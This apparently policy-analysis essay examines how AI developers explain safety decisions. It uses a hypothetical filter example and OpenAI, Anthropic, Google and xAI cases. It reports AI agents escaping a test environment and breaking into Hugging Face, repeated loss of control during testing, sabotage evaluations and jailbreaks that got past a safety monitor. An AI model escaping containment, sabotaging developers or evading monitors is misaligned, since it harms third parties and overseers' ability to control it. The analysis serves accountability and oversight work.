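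The same calculation could help an AI regulator decide which discretion to leave with developers. If developers filed 30 reports in a year about switching off internal monitoring, and three gave specific reasons while 12 gave none, the ratio would be 0.25, and a fixed rule with a few exceptions would probably work better. If 20 reports gave specific reasons and two gave none, the ratio would be 10, and the discretion would look worth keeping. The regulator would still have to check whether the specific reasons were good.

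### What an AI entry should contain

A report on a single safety decision needs more detail than a British company's explanation does. Anyone can find out how long a chair has served, so a shareholder has to judge only the reason for keeping that person. A reader of an AI developer's report usually can't see how often a filter failed or what the testers tried. The report therefore has to supply the facts as well as the reasoning. A useful entry would cover six things:

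- The clause the developer applied, how it interpreted any unclear words, and whether it had interpreted them differently before. Without this, a change of interpretation looks like an ordinary test result.
- The evidence, including how the developer ran the tests, which results were unfavourable and what it did not test. A pass rate alone tells the reader little.
- The alternatives the developer rejected, and why. A risk may look acceptable until the reader learns that a two-week delay would have halved it.
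- Any dissent from people with relevant expertise. The developer can describe the objection without naming the person, so that staff are less afraid to put objections in writing.
- Who decided, whose advice they rejected, and whether they were also responsible for getting the product out.
- What would reverse the decision, stated as something that an identified person can observe, with a date for the next review and the action that would follow.

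The first three items and the last largely extend the FRC's advice, but its five criteria do not mention the other two, dissent and who decided. These two matter more in AI because a small group inside a company can settle a technical question that outsiders don't know was in dispute. A reader who learns that three of five experts objected will want to look much more closely at the evidence.

Headings alone will not stop a developer from using stock phrases such as "considered a range of alternatives" and "all perspectives informed the decision". Each item should therefore require something that could turn out to be wrong, such as a number, an event or a date. The developer should also later update the entry with what happened. According to Macfarlanes, the 2026 FRC review found that companies often confused the outcome of a decision with the decision. "We strengthened the filter" describes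 a decision, while "the share of attacks that got through fell from 7% to 3%" describes an outcome.

### One decision explained twice

Birch's decision to accept a filter that 7% of attacks got past can serve as an example. A weak entry might read:

> After extensive testing by internal and external experts, Birch determined that its safeguards against biological misuse are adequate under its safety framework. Birch carefully considered the relevant risks and benefits in reaching this decision. It takes these risks seriously and will continue to monitor the situation and adjust its safeguards as appropriate.

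Birch could publish this whether 1% of the attacks had succeeded or 60%. A strong entry about the same decision might look like this, with all details invented:

| Item | Birch's entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | The framework requires "adequate" safeguards against biological misuse before release. The safety officer interpreted this to mean that a novice is very unlikely to get the several answers needed for a weapon before Birch closes the account. Birch had not defined the word before. |
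| Evidence | Twelve outside testers with biology degrees made 200 attempts, each lasting up to four hours. Fourteen succeeded (7%). Birch closes an account at its fifth blocked request. It tested the filter only in English. |
| Alternatives rejected | A six-week delay to train a better filter, which engineers expected to halve the success rate: rejected because of the lost sales. A broader filter: rejected because it also blocked 20% of ordinary biology questions in a trial. |
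| Dissent | Two of five biosecurity advisers recommended the delay. They argued that an attacker could reuse a prompt that had worked once, or open new accounts. |
| Who decided | The safety officer decided on 20 March, and the chief executive approved the decision on 21 March. The chief executive is also responsible for the release date. |
| What would reverse it | Testers will make another 200 attempts every month. If 20 or more succeed, Birch will restrict biology questions to vetted users within 48 hours. It will review the decision by 30 June in any case. |

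The strong entry lets readers question Birch's decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. Many readers will think six weeks of sales was a poor reason to reject a better filter, and they can make that objection only because Birch disclosed the alternative. An expert could also ask why the testers had just four hours, or whether the filter works in Spanish. In July, anyone could ask for the results of the monthly tests.

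Readers can also use the condition for reversal to check whether Birch chose its limit sensibly. With only 200 attempts, a measured rate of 7% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 4% and 11%, assuming that the attempts are independent. Even if the true rate stayed at exactly 7%, about one monthly test in 14 would produce 20 or more successes by chance. Birch would then restrict access unnecessarily, probably at least once a year. It might accept that in order to notice a real deterioration quickly, or it might choose a higher limit and run more tests. Readers could judge either choice more easily than a promise to adjust safeguards "as appropriate".

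Not everything in the entry should be public. An attacker could exploit the fact that Birch tested its filter only in English. Birch could give the full entry to a regulator and publish a version that mentions a gap in the testing without describing it. The public version would be less informative than the full entry, but still far more informative than the weak entry.

### The entry and the safety case

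A safety case gives the fuller argument that an entry depends on. It starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model does not give novices enough help to make a biological weapon". It then divides that claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions that connect them. This structure shows which parts of the argument matter most.

In Birch's case, much depends on the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently, which a reader could easily miss. Suppose an attacker needs three separate answers and has one account, which Birch closes at the fifth blocked request. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, the attacker has only about a 1% chance of getting all three answers before the account is closed, which makes the filter look quite strong.

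The two dissenting advisers assumed that a prompt which works once will keep working. In that case, the attacker needs only one success before the fifth blocked request, which has a probability of 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. With ten accounts, the probability rises to about 97%. All three calculations use the same 7% test result. The safety of the release depends on whether attackers can reuse prompts and open new accounts, which Birch's 200 attempts were not designed to test.

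A safety case could reveal this weakness, while a short entry might report only the 7%. But a safety case doesn't have to record which alternatives the developer rejected, who disagreed or who made the decision. A team can also write one to defend a release its leaders have already chosen, and select evidence that supports it. The entry makes this harder to hide because it includes the objections and the rejected alternatives.

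The safety case would contain the full technical argument, and each entry would identify the claim that the decision relied on and explain what had changed. This would keep entries short enough to read. Entries could not replace the safety case, because each covers only one decision, and several decisions that look reasonable separately can together undermine the same claim.

A developer would also need to write an entry when it learns something new but doesn't change its safety case. If a researcher showed Birch in May that successful prompts could be reused, the 1% estimate would no longer hold. Birch might still have a good reason to keep the model on the market, such as identity checks it had since added to stop people from opening ten accounts, but it would have to explain why a 30% chance per account was acceptable.

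## Explanations that AI developers have published

Birch's entry is tidier than most of what AI developers publish. Developers tend to give their reasons in long system cards, on policy pages and in replies to reporters, and one document may cover dozens of decisions. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is one of the most useful examples. In it, OpenAI explained how dangerous it considered the model, what an unclear clause in its framework required, and why it thought its safeguards were good enough. Critics disputed OpenAI's reading of the clause within a week.

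### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels that call for safeguards, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model.

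OpenAI explained that it had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one took three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested for each skill and would rate a model High only if it did well on all three tests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. The biggest change was on the simulated network test, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. It did about as well as its predecessor on the other two tests.

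OpenAI also described what the tests miss. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI also published a contrary result from Irregular, an outside security lab, which found that the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given.

Readers can see from this explanation which results changed the classification and why OpenAI remained unsure. If OpenAI later classifies a stronger model below High, anyone can ask how that model did on the same three tests.

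### The clause about internal use

Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI put the first kind in place and added a note about the second to the system card.

In the note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers could think that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability required these safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

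If the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably failed to meet it. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not block it as it happened. It conceded that this monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment.

The reading also helped OpenAI only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for that. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that properly. There may be a good reason for the difference, but OpenAI did not give one.

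Some evidence in the same card casts some doubt on the second assumption. In its summary of the simulated attacks, OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about internal use was largely of that kind.

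None of this proves that OpenAI was wrong. Even with improved autonomy, the model may still be far from capable of sabotage inside a company. Apollo used short tasks and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. It also found that the model rarely acted deceptively of its own accord. OpenAI's monitoring likewise suggested that the model had little inclination to work against its developers.

### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

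The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group made three main arguments:

- OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required.
- It could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.
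- Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later criticised Anthropic's rewrite, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion.

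OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable. A model that can't work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything, so it makes some sense to require both capabilities before adding safeguards. But the Midas Project's third argument is strong whichever reading of the framework is right. OpenAI could have amended its framework at any time before the release, and SB 53 would then have required it to publish a justification. Instead, it announced its interpretation in the card for the model that benefited from it.

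The note still helped outsiders assess OpenAI's decision. It contained both the rival reading and the one OpenAI preferred, and a few lines away OpenAI admitted that its tests for autonomy were weak. Without the note, critics could have noticed that a safeguard seemed to be missing but would have had to guess why. They could also hold later models to OpenAI's own reading, under which a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy would need the safeguards.

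OpenAI went by its own reading and published the note with the release, too late to settle which reading was correct before customers got the model. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute beforehand. California's Attorney General could have taken up the matter afterwards, but his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Safeguards that testers got past

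Another judgement in the card drew less attention outside OpenAI, although it concerned a more immediate risk. OpenAI had to decide whether its safeguards would stop customers from using GPT-5.3-Codex for serious cyberattacks. One safeguard was the Safety Reasoner, an automated monitor that classifies requests and answers and can block dangerous ones. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past it.

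In the first of two campaigns, testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many different harmful requests. Six of their 21 submissions were complete universal jailbreaks and 14 were partial ones. In the second, they looked for harmful content that the monitor failed to block, and experts confirmed 132 of their 279 reports. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

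OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed strengthening but that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. It judged the remaining risk low enough for three main reasons: new universal jailbreaks would be difficult to find, people who found one would still face detection and could lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn of publicly known jailbreaks through its bug bounty and fix them quickly.

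The first reason is the weakest. In the first campaign, testers found six complete jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, or about one every 229 hours. The Institute needed about ten hours. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Institute tested a newer model and counted a success if any of up to 200 tries worked. But OpenAI noted that skilled groups had found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups reported none. A serious attacker is likely to be skilled, so an average that includes less skilled groups makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

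Detection is a better argument, because someone who tries 200 times to get one answer is likely to attract attention, even if the last try works. OpenAI's own figures weaken this argument a little. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24% of the answers its monitor flagged were dangerous or high-risk. Human reviewers would have had to check about three false alarms for every real case, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could delay the detection of serious attackers. The proportion of false alarms could be higher or lower in ordinary traffic.

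The third reason covers only jailbreaks that become public. A criminal group with a working method has every reason to keep it secret.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results and listing six remaining risks, including the possibility that attackers could split a large operation into requests that each look harmless. But OpenAI didn't indicate in the card what would have stopped the release. It accepted six complete jailbreaks "based on the nature of the jailbreaks identified" and the other safeguards. Readers can't tell whether 12 would also have been acceptable, or whether one of a different kind would have been enough to delay the release. The card is a public summary of an internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group used when it found the safeguards sufficient. That report may contain the full reasoning, some of which would be unsafe to publish, but OpenAI could have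 disclosed a limit without describing any jailbreaks.

### Whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and rated High. The other was more capable and unreleased. Critics soon asked whether at least one of them qualified for a Critical rating.

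The answer mattered because OpenAI had said in its framework that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In a later statement, OpenAI set out the definition. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help at each step:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems;
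- devise and carry out a new strategy for a cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not cover "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

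The first part of the definition is hard to prove from one attack, since it requires success against many systems. The second part fits better. According to the Bloomberg reporters Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI had given its agents broad hacking assignments, and the agents worked out how to reach Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not new, or that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target, because the agents had used exposed credentials. But it might not have wanted to publicly question the defenses of a company that its own models had just attacked.

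When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. OpenAI then gave its position in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI disclosed about the level |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical. Astra had played no part in the attack. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been High. |
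| 18 August | The attack and the evidence about Astra were separate developments. |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level. |

The last statement, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), implies that OpenAI never classified the unreleased model as Critical, although that model did most of the work in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the model by then. This made its classification less urgent, but the classification still matters because if the model was Critical in the spring or early summer, OpenAI should have stopped developing it then, and an outsider would want to know why it didn't.

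OpenAI's treatment of doubt is again hard to follow. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating because the model did well on three imperfect tests. With Astra, it disclosed after preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out Critical, and it slowed development as a result. A successful attack on a real company seems at least as informative as a preliminary evaluation. OpenAI explained that it had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That helps explain how the attack could happen, but it has little bearing on the model's capability level, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and developers switch off safeguards to find that out.

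In its technical report, published in late August, OpenAI admitted that by late May an internal team had seen models using a software flaw to reach the internet, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contained essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. It lacks what readers would need to assess the dispute about the Critical level: who rated the unreleased model, when they did so, and whether anyone reconsidered the rating after seeing what the model had done in May.

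The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need safeguards against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could reply that the clause covers large-scale internal deployment and that this was a test. Still, Johnston could hold OpenAI to its interpretation only because the company had published it. By mid-August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

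### Ratings that OpenAI did not publish

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

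The Midas Project looked for these ratings in September and found none. Forlini (2026) confirms in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which also covers cyberattacks. But two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

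OpenAI again replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. This doesn't explain why the tiers were missing. Perhaps OpenAI assigned them internally and saw no duty to publish them, or perhaps it thought the older ratings served the same purpose. OpenAI's general assurance gave critics less detail to dispute than the note about GPT-5.3-Codex had.

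The gap was easy to find because OpenAI had made a specific promise, and anyone could check whether three system cards each included four ratings.

### Anthropic's ambiguities

Two of the four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, the late round of evaluations and the replaced tests, involved ambiguous wording in its policy.

Anthropic listed both cases among the instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the policy, though it could have chosen the more convenient reading and reported nothing. It also said it would try to clarify ambiguities in advance from then on. Anthropic handled an unclear clause better than OpenAI did, but it risked much less by doing so. A late evaluation is a small embarrassment, and no law then penalised a company for breaking its framework. OpenAI would have been admitting a possible violation of SB 53 a few weeks after the law took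 effect.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in response to readers who had found the wording unclear. The clarification came about five weeks after the rewrite, and Anthropic did not tie it to a decision about any particular model, so readers had little reason to suspect that the company had picked the meaning that let a model pass.

Anthropic gave a less detailed explanation in May, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It wrote on its policy page that the new version will "better track the threat model of concern". This could mean that the old threshold caught harmless models, missed dangerous ones, or both. Anthropic links to a marked-up copy of the policy, so a specialist can compare the two texts. But a reader who later learns that a model has not crossed the new threshold would also want to know whether it would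 have crossed the old one.

The February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is a more useful example for other developers. Anthropic judged that the model was below the old research threshold but still published a report on its sabotage risk. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every clearly more capable model. Readers therefore got most of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, and less depended on whether Anthropic's judgement was right.

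This approach also makes developers less tempted to find that a model is below a threshold, because they must explain its risks either way. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although Karnofsky did not think the company had given in to it.

### Explanations from Google and xAI

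Gallagher describes two weaker explanations from other developers. Her employer had accused both companies of failing to follow their frameworks, so her account is not neutral, but she gives specific figures.

In a framework published in August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

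This explanation could have merit, since a test based on conversations may reveal little about a model that mostly writes software. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a user's computer than when it only talks. Whoever is right, xAI should have written any exception for coding models before the test result came in. It had published the limit only a week earlier and must have known that a coding model was nearly ready.

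In February 2026, an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

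A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects, from the timing and the jump in performance, that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but Google's first answer contradicts this. That answer would have led a reader to conclude that the old evaluations were all Google had. Google's answer to a second question made clear that it had done more, but not what it had tested or found.

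### The cases against Bovens's definition

The table scores the eight main cases against the three parts of Bovens's definition of accountability.

| Case | Explanation | Questions and judgement | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reading of the clause on internal use | Yes, but addressed to readers in general | Partly: critics disputed it, and the Attorney General would not comment | A penalty under SB 53 |
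| OpenAI, safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, with unfavourable results but no limit | Partly: the full report is internal | A penalty under SB 53, if OpenAI broke its framework or misled the public |
| OpenAI, level of the models in the July attack | Partly: little about the unreleased model | Partly at first; later a state investigation of the attack | A lawsuit, now under way |
| OpenAI, missing risk tiers | No, only a claim of compliance | Partly: reporters got a general reply | A penalty under SB 53 |
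| Anthropic, lapses disclosed in 2024 | Yes | Little: no body had a right to further answers | Damage to its reputation |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 below the research threshold | Yes, with a report on sabotage risk | Partly: readers could examine the report | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| Google, Deep Think | Partly, and only when asked | Partly: the Midas Project asked twice | A penalty under SB 53, if Google broke its framework |
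| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes, in brief | Little | Damage to its reputation; SB 53 was not yet in force |

Some of these scores are debatable. One could score the middle column more generously, since journalists can count as a forum. But most of the critics here could ask questions but not compel answers. For example, OpenAI declined to answer Nolan's question about the Critical level, and she couldn't force it to.

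The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

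In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also says it recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If he is right, OpenAI used its published accounts as a substitute for answering questions.

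OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The court has not yet tested either side's claims. OpenAI has published far more about the attack than most companies would about a failure of their own. But the August report contained admissions that Bonta can now use against the company, and a lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer to publish a short report.

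## Finding missing reports and acting on weak reasons

OpenAI's critics could dispute its reading of the clause on internal use because the company had published it. Outsiders can't criticise a decision that nobody reported. For example, the public didn't know that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 until the company disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). Before then, outsiders could not have asked how Anthropic had decided to use the model.

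Finding an omission requires a second record to compare with the reports. Medical researchers have such a record for clinical trials, and one team used it to check what the published papers had left out.

### Checking clinical trials against their registers

Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers must list the outcomes they will measure in a public register. This protects readers against chance findings. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 12 independent outcomes with a test that gives a false positive one time in 20. They have about a 46% chance of finding at least one apparent effect (1 − 0.95¹²). If they report only that outcome, the drug will seem to work.

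Researchers may still change a trial's outcomes after it starts. CONSORT, a reporting standard that 585 journals endorse, requires them to disclose "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested how well researchers and journals follow this requirement.

The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the trial's original protocol or, if that was not public, with its registry entry. If researchers declared a changed outcome in the paper, the team counted it as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The papers contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial, and left out nearly half of the secondary outcomes specified in advance.

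All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, so the team sent them a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all seven of theirs, at least online. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs.

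The *New England Journal*'s editors answered that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol and registration. The team had found that this took one to seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals* made the better point that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor. But CONSORT lets researchers replace a poor outcome if they disclose the change. Similarly, a developer with a good reason for departing from its framework would still have to report the departure.

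Some journals contributed only a few trials, and an undeclared change does not necessarily alter a trial's main result. The journals that rejected letters did not always have the worst papers. The *New England Journal*'s papers correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five. The study is stronger evidence that a public commitment to explain changes did not ensure that researchers explained them, and that journals often failed to act when someone pointed out the omission.

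The team could find these omissions only because the trial researchers had made specific commitments beforehand. However, only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before the start. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol from the same period. But checking was reliable where the earlier record was clear. The team identified 756 discrepancies and later learned of two mistakes in its own coding.

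The Midas Project could spot that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing because OpenAI had promised them. A promise of "adequate" safeguards is much harder to check. So even if developers explain their decisions afterward, they still need to specify some things in advance, at least which events they will report on.

### Finding omissions inside a developer

AI developers could create a second record by keeping a decision log that auditors can read. Staff would add an entry whenever they made a decision of a listed type. But the developer writes the log as well as the public reports, so an auditor who reads only the entries can't tell what was left out, and neither can the public. A better method is to start from records that computers create automatically, such as records of changes to a filter's settings or interruptions in monitoring, and look for the matching log entries.

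Suppose Birch changed its filter 300 times last year and failed to log 30 of the changes. An auditor who checks 30 of the 300 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one unlogged change. If Birch failed to log only three, the chance falls to about 27%. Sampling can reveal a habit of not reporting, but it can easily miss a single decision that someone wanted to hide. An auditor could improve the odds by checking every change made in the weeks before a release.

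Anthropic plans to collect similar records. Its policy for the automated-research threshold includes an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. An outside auditor with access to those logs could also use them to look for missing reports.

Some decisions leave no technical trace, such as dropping a planned test or agreeing in a meeting that "adequate" allows a 7% success rate. Developers can also be unaware of their own lapses. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reporting duty can't reveal a failure that nobody knows about, but outsiders who regularly tested the classifier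 might have found this gap sooner.

Employees can fill some of these gaps because they hear what people decide in meetings. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to investigate, document its findings and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates, which include complaints the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

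Anthropic published its procedure for such reports in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it as a way to report suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under a procedure with that scope, an engineer at Birch who thinks the filter is too weak would have no breach to report if the framework lets the safety officer decide what is adequate. A channel that also accepted reports of unexplained decisions would be more useful, since the engineer would not have to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

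### What an outside compliance review can check

An outside reviewer can look for omissions without waiting for an employee to complain. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could hire a reviewer to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough.

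The paper considers six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, consultants, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. None has every skill needed. The accounting firms have long experience of conducting reviews and handling confidential information but know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had not conducted compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviews, and legal privilege can protect what they find, though a company could also use privilege to keep the findings private.

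Reviewers could see four kinds of information. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company means to make decisions. Procedural sources include internal reports and approval emails. Operational sources include staff interviews, meetings and message threads, and technical sources include test results and system logs. An organisation chart shows who should have approved a release but not what that person approved, so a reviewer looking for unreported decisions needs at least the approval emails, and preferably the interviews and logs too.

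Afterwards, the company could publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned follow-up. Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
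| Method | Check the framework as written | Turn key commitments into specific checks | Turn commitments into an extensive set of checks |
| Publication | A statement that the review took place | The overall result; a summary for key stakeholders | A summary; detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delay | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
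| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist package. A company could show an accounting firm its charts and minutes, announce that a review had taken place, and carry on regardless of what the firm found. The other two packages could uncover missing reports, but the company would still choose the key areas and could choose which findings to agree with.

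Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that vague commitments can turn a review into box-ticking, which Birch could pass easily. They suggest that reviewers list the commitments that are too unclear to check, which would at least record "adequate" as a problem. They also warn that staff may withhold information because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Staff may also behave differently around an annual review if they know its date.

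Giving reviewers access to non-public files also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Developers can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and letting them read the most sensitive ones only on site. The risk justifies controlling access, but it is a poor reason to show reviewers only public documents.

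### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. GovAI calls that threshold a very high bar. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy.

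The terms of a mandatory review are fairly strong. Reviewers need the Trust's approval and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

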